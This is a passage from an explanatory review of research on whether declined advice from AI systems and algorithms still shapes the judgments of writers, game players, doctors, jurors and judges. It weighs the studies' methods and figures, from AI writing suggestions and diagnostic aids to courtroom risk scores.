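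Much of this reflects accepted text, which made up about 31% of the average AI-assisted essay. But in the words people wrote themselves, the odds of covering a topic were also 1.65 times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion about it. If 20% of essays would otherwise cover a topic, that means about 29% would.

This figure doesn't isolate declined suggestions, because people often accept a sentence and then elaborate on it in their own words. It may also overstate the effect of the suggestions, because the AI generated them from what the person had already typed. Someone who began writing about loneliness would tend to see suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. An experiment could separate the suggestions' influence on the writer from the writer's influence on the suggestions by choosing each suggestion's topic at random,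 then examining only the essays whose writers accepted nothing on that topic.

The sessions are also relevant to free disposal. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of an average session of roughly 250 seconds. They appeared only when a writer paused, and the researchers calculated from the pauses of people writing alone that suggestions would have been on screen for only 72 seconds. The researchers attribute the difference of around 40 seconds to reading and judging the AI's text, which takes time whether or not the writer accepts the suggestion.

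Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, used a measure that could help isolate refusals. They had 47 people write two responses to a short story, one with an AI suggestion on screen and one without, and scored every response for its similarity to the AI's text. The scores from people who had never seen that text show how much overlap to expect when everyone writes about the same story.

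When the AI supplied a full answer, the share of distinct words in common with it was 12.8% among those who saw it and 10.4% among those who didn't. When the AI supplied only bullet points, the difference in shared words was too small to distinguish from chance. Ten of the 47 did not report using the suggestion, but the scores pool them with the 37 who did, so these results, too, are about advice in general. Scoring those ten separately would directly test whether declined wording leaves traces, though the sample would be very small.

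Advice that people reject can also give them a new option. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri studied players of a computer game who managed a kitchen after its best cook had left. An algorithm had analysed earlier games and produced a tip to have the server cook twice. The tip seemed wrong because the server took 12 time steps to cook a burger, while the remaining cook took 8. But it was part of the fastest strategy because it left the cook free for other work.

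The researchers read comments from 247 players who had received this tip. Many had ignored it at first. For some of these players, the tip served as a focal point, an option that stands out and so is natural to try when nothing else works. One player ignored it for two rounds and then tried it in the next two, and their time fell from 38 steps to 34, the minimum possible.

Lee and Sinchaisri followed this up with 60 new players. About 30% agreed that they had initially thought the tip was probably flawed and had not intended to follow it. Of those, 47% still agreed that it had highlighted ideas they would not have thought of otherwise.

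Of the studies discussed here, this one looks most directly at people who refused advice, but its evidence is weak. Forty-seven percent of that group is only eight or nine players, and people are poor judges of what influenced them. The original experiment also repeated the tip before each round, so a player who ignored it in round three and used it in round five may have accepted it when she read it again, rather than acting on the lingering effect of a refusal. A better test would show the tip once and compare the later strategies of people who refused it with those of similar players who never saw it.

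The researchers see this effect as an opportunity and suggest that designers could focus less on convincing people to adopt a tip and more on drawing their attention to strategies worth exploring. A good tip can then help even people who initially reject it, but a bad tip could direct their attention to the wrong strategies in the same way.

### Confidence and willingness to say "I don't know"

When someone has too little information to answer a question, the best response is often to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to do this. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model,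 Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In some conditions, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining.

| Experiment | How people got the AI's answer | Payment for accuracy | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request | No | 44% | 3% |
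| 2 | On request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to unwanted advice, because the AI's answer appeared beside every question whether or not the participant wanted it. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27% without AI to 7% with it. Paying for accuracy raised the share with AI to 14%, and Marcoccia and colleagues infer that payment made people more willing to override the AI. Even so, far fewer people declined to answer than in the group without AI.

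These results don't isolate people who rejected the AI's answer. The simplest explanation for the drop in "I don't know" responses is that people who had no answer took the AI's, which would be accepted advice and a case of automation bias. In the fourth experiment without payment, wrong answers rose from 38% to 92% of the total. Of that 54-point increase, 34 points correspond to the fall in "I don't know" responses and 20 to the fall in correct answers. People copying the AI's wrong answers could account for the whole increase.

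People who decide that the AI is wrong can still either give their own answer or abstain. A participant who reads that the uniform is blue, and is sure that it wasn't, might admit that she doesn't know the colour, or she might feel that she ought to name one because the AI answered confidently. The AI's answers came from a fixed set, so researchers could sort responses by whether they matched the AI's. If participants who saw AI advice gave more non-matching wrong answers than the group without AI, this would suggest that advice discourages people from abstaining even when they reject it.

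The confidence results have a similar problem. In the second experiment without payment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. That average includes everyone who adopted the AI's answer, and they may have been confident because they thought the AI was right. People who rejected the answer could have become less confident, since Marcoccia and colleagues note that advice that conflicts with a person's own tentative belief normally lowers confidence. For example, a doctor who rejects an AI's dose may keep her own but feel less sure of it. If the people who refused reacted this way, their confidence fell even though the average rose.

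The questions were also unusual because the AI almost always got them wrong. When the researchers tried newer models, all of them failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. With a reliable AI, answering more often would be partly sensible, so it would be harder to tell good use of advice from a lost ability to admit ignorance.

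## Doctors given AI recommendations on test cases

Doctors' expertise should weaken the influence of AI advice they have dismissed. To test this, researchers ask doctors to judge real scans, tissue slides or patient records with and without an AI's recommendation. The doctors' answers on these test cases don't affect patient care. In these studies, doctors often moved toward advice that was worse than their own judgment, but it is much less clear how many of them had rejected that advice.

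### Percentages and doses

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round they judged half the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images but made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers measured movement with a variant of the weight of advice:

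reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

On average, the experts moved 0.51 of the way to the AI's figure, 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The AI cut the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

A separate regression gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate 0.55. For images where the AI's figure was less accurate than the expert's first estimate, its weight was still 0.30. The researchers conclude that experts could not fully disregard inaccurate suggestions. But nobody asked the experts which suggestions they had rejected, and some of the 0.30 may reflect sensible use of advice that looked sound.

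These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. The reliance formula ignores direction, so an expert who first estimated 40, saw the AI's 60 and then estimated 30 would score 0.25 despite moving away from the advice. The experiment also had no group that estimated twice without AI. If the truth is 50, an expert's first estimate is 30 and the AI's estimate is 52, the expert would probably go above 30 on a fresh look two weeks later anyway, but the regression would count that change as AI influence. Rougher first estimates under the countdown would make this problem worse, which may explain part of the apparent effect of time pressure. The 0.30 is more convincing than the 0.44 because, on the images behind it, a second estimate without AI should usually have been closer to the expert's first estimate than to the AI's.

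Nagendran and colleagues' result may also overstate the AI's influence. When intensive-care doctors saw an AI's dose, their fluid prescriptions differed from unaided ones by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, or 85 when the dose came with an explanation listing five features of the patient. When they instead saw the doses that other doctors had given in similar cases, the difference was 70. Only the two AI figures were statistically significant. If a difference of 70 can arise by chance, some of the 90 is presumably ordinary disagreement between doctors.

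Prescriptions varied more from doctor to doctor when the suggested dose was higher than what unaided doctors gave, and less when it was lower. If every doctor had adopted the AI's dose, the variation would have disappeared, so the group moved toward the advice without fully adopting it. The extra variation could come from many doctors moving part of the way, or from a few adopting the dose while others ignored it. Without a first estimate from each doctor, researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

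Afterwards, most of the doctors rated the explanations as not very useful. Senior doctors gave them an average of 2.0 out of 5 and trainees 2.2. These ratings were unrelated to how closely the doctors' doses matched the recommendations that came with explanations. One reason may be that the explanations had no measurable effect beyond that of the recommended dose alone, so there was little influence for the ratings to correlate with. Doctors' general enthusiasm for AI did not significantly predict how close their doses were to the AI's either.

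### Why a diagnosis can hide a shift

Laboratories need about 25% tumour cells in a sample for direct DNA sequencing, because with fewer the test can miss a mutation. The pathology researchers therefore also scored each estimate by whether it fell on the correct side of 25%. By this measure, the experts seemed hard to sway. They crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 AI-assisted readings, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct reading in 38.

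The 38 make up 7% of all readings, but that total includes many where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. So the risk of abandoning a correct reading when the AI contradicts it must be higher than 7%.

The same experts moved about halfway toward the AI on one measure and rarely changed their answer on the other. The difference comes from how far the first estimate was from the line:

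smallest weight that changes the answer = (threshold − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A yes-or-no measure can miss large shifts in judgment far from the cutoff and record small shifts near it as complete reversals. With a cutoff of 25, an expert who first says 60 and sees the AI say 10 has to move more than 0.7 of the way toward the AI's number to change her answer. She could drop to 30, a weight of 0.6 on the advice, and the study would still count her answer as unchanged. If she first says 27, a weight of 0.12 is enough to reverse it.

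To make a diagnosis, a doctor has to turn a degree of suspicion into a yes or a no. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance of a brain bleed, then sees an AI alert and raises her estimate to 30%. She writes "no bleed" either way, but at 30% she might order a second scan. A study that recorded only her diagnosis would miss that effect.

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, directly counted how often doctors refused an AI's diagnosis. Three professors and ten residents classified 100 eardrum images as chronic infection with a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same images with help from an AI that was right on 95 of them. Their first diagnosis had differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and refused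 it in 104, keeping their first diagnosis 90 times and switching to the third option 14 times.

The advice may well have had no effect in those 90 cases. But the doctors had only three options, so they could not move slightly toward the AI's answer, and the study did not record how confident they were.

The 14 are harder to interpret. The AI's disagreement might have convinced a doctor that her first diagnosis was wrong but not that the AI's was right, or she might simply have seen the image differently after three months. Doctors do change their minds without prompting. In 801 readings their first diagnosis matched the AI's, and in 33 of those (4%) they went from a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI supported the right one. Yi and colleagues attribute these reversals to ordinary variation between readings. The rate for third diagnoses was higher, at 13%, but the disputed images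 were probably harder, so doctors would have changed their minds about them more often anyway. A group that made both diagnoses without AI would have shown how much more often.

When doctors rejected the AI's advice, they were usually wrong. Their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of these 104 cases, and junior residents were right in 8 of 48. If the AI's answer left some of these doctors less sure of their own, that usually benefited their patients.

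### When outcomes contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians the evidence they needed to recognize bad AI advice. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an imaginary disease. According to the instructions, an AI had classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups.

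| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "high sensitivity" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "low sensitivity" (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

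Most of this is accepted advice, since the physicians had no reason at first to doubt the labels and were following them whenever they treated patients accordingly. The experiments matter for rejected advice because the labels affected what evidence the physicians gathered. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so she saw little of how such patients did without the drug. If she stopped believing the labels after the last patient, she would still have only the evidence she had collected while she believed them.

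More balanced evidence did not solve the problem. In the second experiment, physicians left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and most of those left untreated could be expected to recover anyway. Physicians still rated a useless drug 47 out of 100 for "low sensitivity" patients.

After the first experiment, physicians rated how reliable the AI's classification had been. Those who rated it low had favoured the "high sensitivity" patients about as much as those who rated it high. This resembles residual influence, since physicians who distrusted the advice had still acted on it. But because they gave their ratings afterwards, some may have trusted the labels while treating patients and stopped trusting them later. The instructions also didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues think physicians would have taken the recoveries more seriously if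 they had known the system was experimental.

### Doctors who resisted wrong advice

Doctors often stick with a correct diagnosis when an AI gives a wrong one. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, had 22 endoscopists look for early cancer in videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. In 70 cases, an endoscopist had been right without AI and then saw a wrong AI prediction. The endoscopist kept the correct diagnosis in 50 of them.

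Too much resistance to the AI was the more common problem. In 154 cases, the endoscopist was wrong without AI and stayed wrong when the AI was right. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't give a specific reason for disregarding the AI beyond saying that it "did not feel right". Having AI raised their confidence on average, but the detailed confidence figures cover only diagnoses that changed, so they can't show whether endoscopists who rejected the AI's advice became less confident.

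Another 11 diagnoses went from right to wrong even though the AI was also right. Roser and colleagues classify these as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms. Ordinary variation seems a more likely explanation, because Yi and colleagues attribute the same kind of reversal to it, and these reversals occurred in fewer than 2% of the 640 cases where the endoscopist and the AI had both been right.

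In Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), *Do as AI say*, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine diagnosed eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with written advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Among radiologists, 28% got both of those cases right and 28% got both wrong. Among the other doctors, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong.

Gaube and colleagues describe doctors who got both cases right despite wrong advice as critical, and those who got both wrong as susceptible, but two cases are too few to identify types of doctor. Radiologists were right about half the time when the advice was wrong. If each of them had tossed a coin on each case, a quarter would have got both right and a quarter both wrong, which is close to what happened. The study also had no group without advice, so some of the errors may have had nothing to do with the advice.

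Human experts wrote all the advice in the experiment, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but their lower opinion did not measurably protect them from its errors. The supposed source made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses, whether the advice was right or wrong.

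*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Where this was measured, clinicians agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones. Five studies found that experts followed AI less often than non-experts did, and five found no clear relationship between expertise and following AI. Eighteen studies measured what clinicians did with the advice, and only two of those used weight of advice. The others mostly recorded whether clinicians agreed with the AI or switched their answer.

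### Liability for disagreeing with an AI

A rejected recommendation can also affect the doctor because other people may see it later. According to *Radiologist burnout*, an article on the pressures AI adds to radiologists' work, some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images. If the radiologist dismisses an alert and the patient comes to harm, a lawyer may be able to show a jury that the AI had found the problem.

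Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors judging a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung abnormality. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the case description didn't mention AI, and 50% did when an AI had also missed the bleed. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had found what the radiologist missed, the share was 72.9% in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the lung case. Telling jurors how often the AI made mistakes reduced these shares.

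The jurors knew that the AI had been right and that the patient had suffered because the radiologist rejected its advice. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm harms no patient and is unlikely to be sued, so the experiment covers only rejections that turn out badly.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, also varied whether the doctor's decision was conventional. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended chemotherapy dose, then rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants rated rejecting it as less reasonable than accepting it. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, they rated the two decisions about equally.

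In that comparison, a doctor who rejects the AI's recommendation of the standard dose also gives an unusual treatment. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. The 1,202 American participants rated the standard dose 5.45 when the AI agreed with it and 5.03 when it didn't. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. Disagreeing with the AI lowered the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, this penalty roughly cancelled out the benefit of giving the standard one.

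The German samples were less consistent. The study included 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The physicians clearly penalised disagreement with the AI only when it led to the nonstandard dose, while German laypeople did so only when it led to the standard dose. Average ratings were above the middle of the scale in every group, so participants did not generally regard overruling the AI as unreasonable.

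A record of the doctor's independent judgment seems to help her with jurors. In a later juror experiment reported by AJMC (2026), 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only with the AI's alert in view. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then with it, and reached the same conclusion both times, 74 of 140 (53%) did. That is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when no AI was used, and both experiments used the same hypothetical case, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

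Bettelheim reports that real courts have set few precedents on the matter, and that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. In the meantime, the possibility of a lawsuit could change what doctors do after they reject advice. Michael Bernstein, who led the earlier juror study, worries that they will order extra scans to protect themselves. A radiologist might be certain that an alert is false and still order a follow-up scan to document that she checked. Her diagnosis would be the same as without the AI, but the patient would get a scan that she would not otherwise have ordered. The rejected advice would still have influenced her, but through a deliberate choice rather than anchoring. The juror experiments did not observe doctors, so they can't show how often this happens.

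### What test cases leave out

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, an experiment with chest X-rays, tested whether it mattered if the AI's results stayed in the patient's file or were deleted. The paper's main stated limitation is that the radiologists knew a mistake would have no legal, financial or ethical consequences. Fear of a lawsuit is hard to reproduce with a test case, and doctors with more at stake might check the AI more carefully or might be less willing to overrule it.

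Most test cases also end with a single decision, whereas an intensive-care doctor at the bedside can give fluid, watch the patient's blood pressure and change the dose. If the AI's advice has left her dose a few millilitres too high, she might correct it within the hour, or she might use it as the starting point for her next adjustment. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their written cases leave out this process of learning from a patient over time.

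The doctors in the ear study disagreed with the AI unusually often. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 38% of readings, partly because Yi and colleagues left out completely normal ears. A doctor in an ordinary clinic would probably disagree with the AI less often and might treat a rare disagreement as more of a warning. The study also couldn't test whether habitual use of AI during training affects doctors' ability to diagnose without it.

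Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. They also cite deployments in which clinicians rejected AI recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgment, and patients' outcomes did not change. Rejected advice may therefore influence clinicians less in practice than in experiments. But patient outcomes are a blunt measure of influence, and raising a dose from 40 to 46 millilitres an hour would be very unlikely to change them detectably.

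## Judges: hypothetical cases, court records and a field trial

Judges regularly have to set information aside. In a trial without a jury, a judge who excludes evidence must decide the case as if she had never seen it, and higher courts presume that she can. In experiments with hypothetical cases, judges often failed to do this. In real courts, however, algorithmic risk scores seem to have changed few decisions.

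### Evidence that judges had to ignore

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reported experiments with 265 sitting judges. Each judge read several hypothetical cases and ruled on them. For each case, a control group read only the admissible facts, while other judges also read information that the law required them to ignore.

One case concerned a teacher who lost his right arm when a delivery truck hit him. The company admitted fault, so the judges only had to set the damages. Some judges also read that the teacher's lawyer had demanded either $175,000 or $10 million in failed settlement talks, and were reminded that such talks are not admissible evidence. Judges who read the low demand awarded $612,000 on average, compared with $1,396,000 in their control group. Those who read the high demand awarded an average of $2,210,000, compared with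 $808,000 in their control group.

The demands shifted the whole range of awards, though few judges can have adopted them outright. At least three-quarters of those who read the low demand awarded $250,000 or more, and at least three-quarters of those who read the high one awarded $3 million or less.

A few very large awards inflate the averages. The median award was $500,000 with the low demand and $600,000 without it, and $1 million with the high demand and $700,000 without it. If each award is a weighted combination of the judge's own figure and the demand, as with Yoon and Fong's random prices, the averages imply a weight of 0.64 on the low demand and 0.15 on the high one, while the medians imply 0.24 and 0.03. By either measure, the $10 million demand got less weight than the low one but moved awards by more dollars. Schultze and colleagues found the same pattern for advice that was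 far from a person's first estimate.

A plaintiff who demands $175,000 to settle reveals something about how he values his claim, and Wistrich and colleagues acknowledge that the demands were arguably relevant. The law still requires judges to ignore them, so that people can negotiate candidly. The experiment therefore tests whether judges can obey that rule, not whether the demands made their awards less accurate.

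In another case, a consultant was suing a film studio for a producer credit that he said it had promised him. Some judges read an excerpt from a taped conversation in which he admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. These judges then had to rule themselves on whether the tape was privileged, meaning that the court could not use it. Of the 24 who ruled that it was, 29.2% found for the consultant, compared with 55.6% of the 45 judges who never saw the excerpt.

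Another 12 judges ordered the tape's disclosure, so comparing only the 24 who excluded it with the control group risks the sorting error described earlier. But among all 36 who read the excerpt, 27.8% decided for the consultant, so the randomised comparison shows an effect of about the same size. Sorting could explain the result among the 24 only if nearly all of the other 12 would otherwise have favoured the consultant, which is unlikely because their ruling hurt him.

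Some judges wrote that they would withdraw from such a case, evidently because they doubted that they could ignore the tape. One drew an extra box labelled "recuse self" and ticked it. Wistrich and colleagues similarly recommend that courts have one judge handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence and another decide the case.

The table shows the results for all the cases. In cases where judges had to rule on whether to use the information, the last column covers only those who refused.

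| Information to ignore | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $175,000 settlement demand | Average award | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| $10 million settlement demand | Average award | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Privileged tape | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average award | $778,000 | $685,000 |
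| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search found | Found the search justified | 24% | 28% |
| Confession taken after police refused a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

The difference for the old fraud convictions was only marginally significant, and the last two differences were not significant at all.

### A request that judges refused

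The sentencing case comes closest to rejected advice, because the prosecution asked for a specific increase and most judges refused it. A man convicted of possessing methamphetamine faced 78 to 97 months in prison under the federal sentencing guidelines. He had told prosecutors that he had helped make the drug and that a 15-year-old girl had tried it, and they had promised not to use this against him. They broke the promise and asked the judge to raise the range to 151 to 188 months.

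Thirteen of the 15 judges who read this request refused it. In the control group, 12 of 13 judges had given the minimum of 78 months and one had given 60, whom the researchers left out of the comparison. Among the 13 who refused the request, only six gave 78 months, and the average was 85.9. Relative to the bottom of the range they had refused, their average weight was:

(85.9 − 78) ÷ (151 − 78) = 0.11

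Sorting cannot easily explain this result. No control judge gave more than 78 months, so whichever judges refused the request would probably have given 78 months or less if they had never read it.

But the groups were very small, and the request contained a disturbing fact as well as a longer sentence. Wistrich and colleagues think the fact changed the judges' impression of the defendant. If so, the result resembles the continued influence of retracted information more than anchoring on a number, and a recommended sentence with no new facts might have had less effect.

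### When judges did ignore the evidence

In two of the cases, judges ruled much as if they had never seen the forbidden information. In one, a police officer thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. The control group decided whether to grant him a warrant to search the boot. The other judges learned that he had searched it without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon, and had to decide whether he had good enough reason to search. About a quarter of each group said yes.

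The other case was an armed robbery. The police had kept questioning a suspect after he asked for a lawyer, and he confessed with details that only the robber would have known. Of the 54 judges who read the confession, 53 excluded it, and those 53 convicted him about as often as judges who had never read it.

With groups this large, the experiments would probably have detected a difference of 30 percentage points, roughly the effect of the tape and the sexual history. But the search experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a ten-point difference, so a smaller leftover effect remains possible.

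Wistrich and colleagues offer several tentative explanations. Judges may have rules of thumb for common situations, such as never approving a search on the basis of smell alone. They may have demanded stronger proof to make up for what they knew. They may also have been more careful because higher courts often review rulings on searches but rarely overturn damages awards. If the first explanation is right, AI advice should influence judges least where they have a settled rule and most where they must choose a number with little guidance.

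Judges may also have used some of the evidence on purpose. A judge who believes the consultant is lying might decide that justice matters more than the privilege. Wistrich and colleagues think most judges were trying to follow the rules. They argue that no sense of justice would lead judges to award less after a low demand and more after a high one. That argument is stronger for the high demand than for the low one, because a judge could reasonably feel that a man willing to accept $175,000 doesn't need $1.4 million.

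### Risk scores in experiments with the public

The machine advice courts use most is the risk score, an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Most scores come from simple statistical formulas, not modern AI, but the same question applies because a judge reads the score and then makes her own decision.

In one experiment, researchers showed online participants descriptions of 40 real defendants from Florida, with risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool. They had secretly lowered the scores for some participants and raised them for others, by up to three points in each case. Participants' own ratings of the defendants averaged 3.9 among those who saw the lowered scores and 6.0 among those who saw the raised scores.

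Participants had no reason to doubt the altered scores, so this mostly shows that people use advice they believe. When the same researchers ran a version with the genuine scores, participants who saw them predicted reoffending correctly 51% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw no scores. The difference was not significant. Badly wrong advice can therefore change people's ratings a lot, while advice similar to what they would have thought anyway can leave their accuracy about the same.

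People also seem less willing to reverse a prediction than to shift a rating. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, cites an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

A risk score might also change how much weight a person gives to risk. In a bail decision, a judge weighs the danger of a new crime against the liberty of someone who has not been convicted of the charge. In another experiment with members of the public, Green and Chen found that risk scores changed both participants' estimates of risk and how they weighed it in such decisions. A judge might therefore reject a score as too high and still give risk more weight than she otherwise would have, because it is the only consideration with a number attached. The experiment did not test whether rejected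 scores have this effect.

### The Dane County trial

The first randomised field trial of risk scores and judges' decisions, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that court staff calculated a Public Safety Assessment for each person arrested, using the person's age and criminal history. It scored the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A second formula turned the scores into a recommendation either to set cash bail or to release the person on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court.

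Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, and prosecutors couldn't see or manipulate them, so the assignment of printouts was effectively random. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and past.

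At first glance, the printout had no influence. Among the first 1,891 cases, judges released 705 people on a signature bond in each group. But that total conceals changes in opposite directions, which appear when the cases are split by what the formula recommended, using figures from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*:

| The formula's recommendation | Judge set cash bail, no printout | Judge set cash bail, with printout |
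|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |

So judges moved toward the recommendation in both kinds of case, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, judges made the recommended decision in 75.5% of cases when they saw the recommendation and in 69.9% when they didn't. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the advice, which added only 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges with the printout followed its recommendations 70% of the time, which makes the advice look more influential than it was.

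Those 5.6 points are a small share of all cases but a larger share of the cases where the advice could have changed the decision. Without the printout, judges disagreed with the recommendation about 30% of the time. If the printout never led a judge to decide against its recommendation, it turned nearly a fifth of those disagreements into agreement. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 32%.

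Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report the final results, which cover all cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They also found some influence, with modest but statistically significant shifts toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the printout, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, and the use of larger bail hardly increased.

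The printout did not make the decisions detectably better or worse. In the first 1,891 cases, it made no significant difference to how often judges set cash bail for people who would have behaved well without bail, or released people who went on to miss court or commit a crime. In the full trial, 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the judge had the printout and 27% when the judge did not, also not a significant difference.

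Danser and colleagues give two likely reasons. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people very well, and bail seems to have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested.

If that is right, crime figures could not have revealed much influence on judges. Suppose the printout changed the decision in 6% of cases, and 5% of the people in those cases behaved differently as a result. The printout would have changed behavior in about three cases per thousand, and some of those changes would have offset each other.

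### Sentencing in Virginia and Maryland

Virginia's courts began using risk scores for some sentences in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders with low scores, the state's guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison. The score had a sharp cutoff, so offenders just above and just below it were nearly identical except for the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that people just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

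Judges still rejected most of the advice, giving an alternative to fewer than half of the people for whom the guidelines recommended one. Some of the 23% could come from judges who sent a low-scoring offender to prison anyway, but for a shorter term than they would have otherwise. That would be an effect of rejected advice, but the published average combines these offenders with those who avoided prison.

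Judges also had reasons to depart from the scores deliberately. Young people scored as high-risk because they reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had fully followed the recommendations, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It actually rose by 4 points. Sentencing of young people therefore moved part of the way toward the recommendations even though many judges resisted them, but the increase could have come entirely from cases where judges accepted the advice.

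For sex offenders, the guidelines allowed longer sentences for people with high scores but made no provision for shorter ones. Yet sentences fell on average after the scores were introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, since a judge who releases someone early can point to the score if that person reoffends. As with the radiologist's fear of a lawsuit, the recommendation affects the decision because other people may later see it.

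Over time, Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less, perhaps because they didn't find them useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as reassurance that the scores are not causing automation bias. The decline is less informative about rejected advice. Average use could have fallen because the scores came to influence all judges less, or because more judges stopped reading them. In the second case, judges who still read the scores and dismissed them might be influenced as much as ever.

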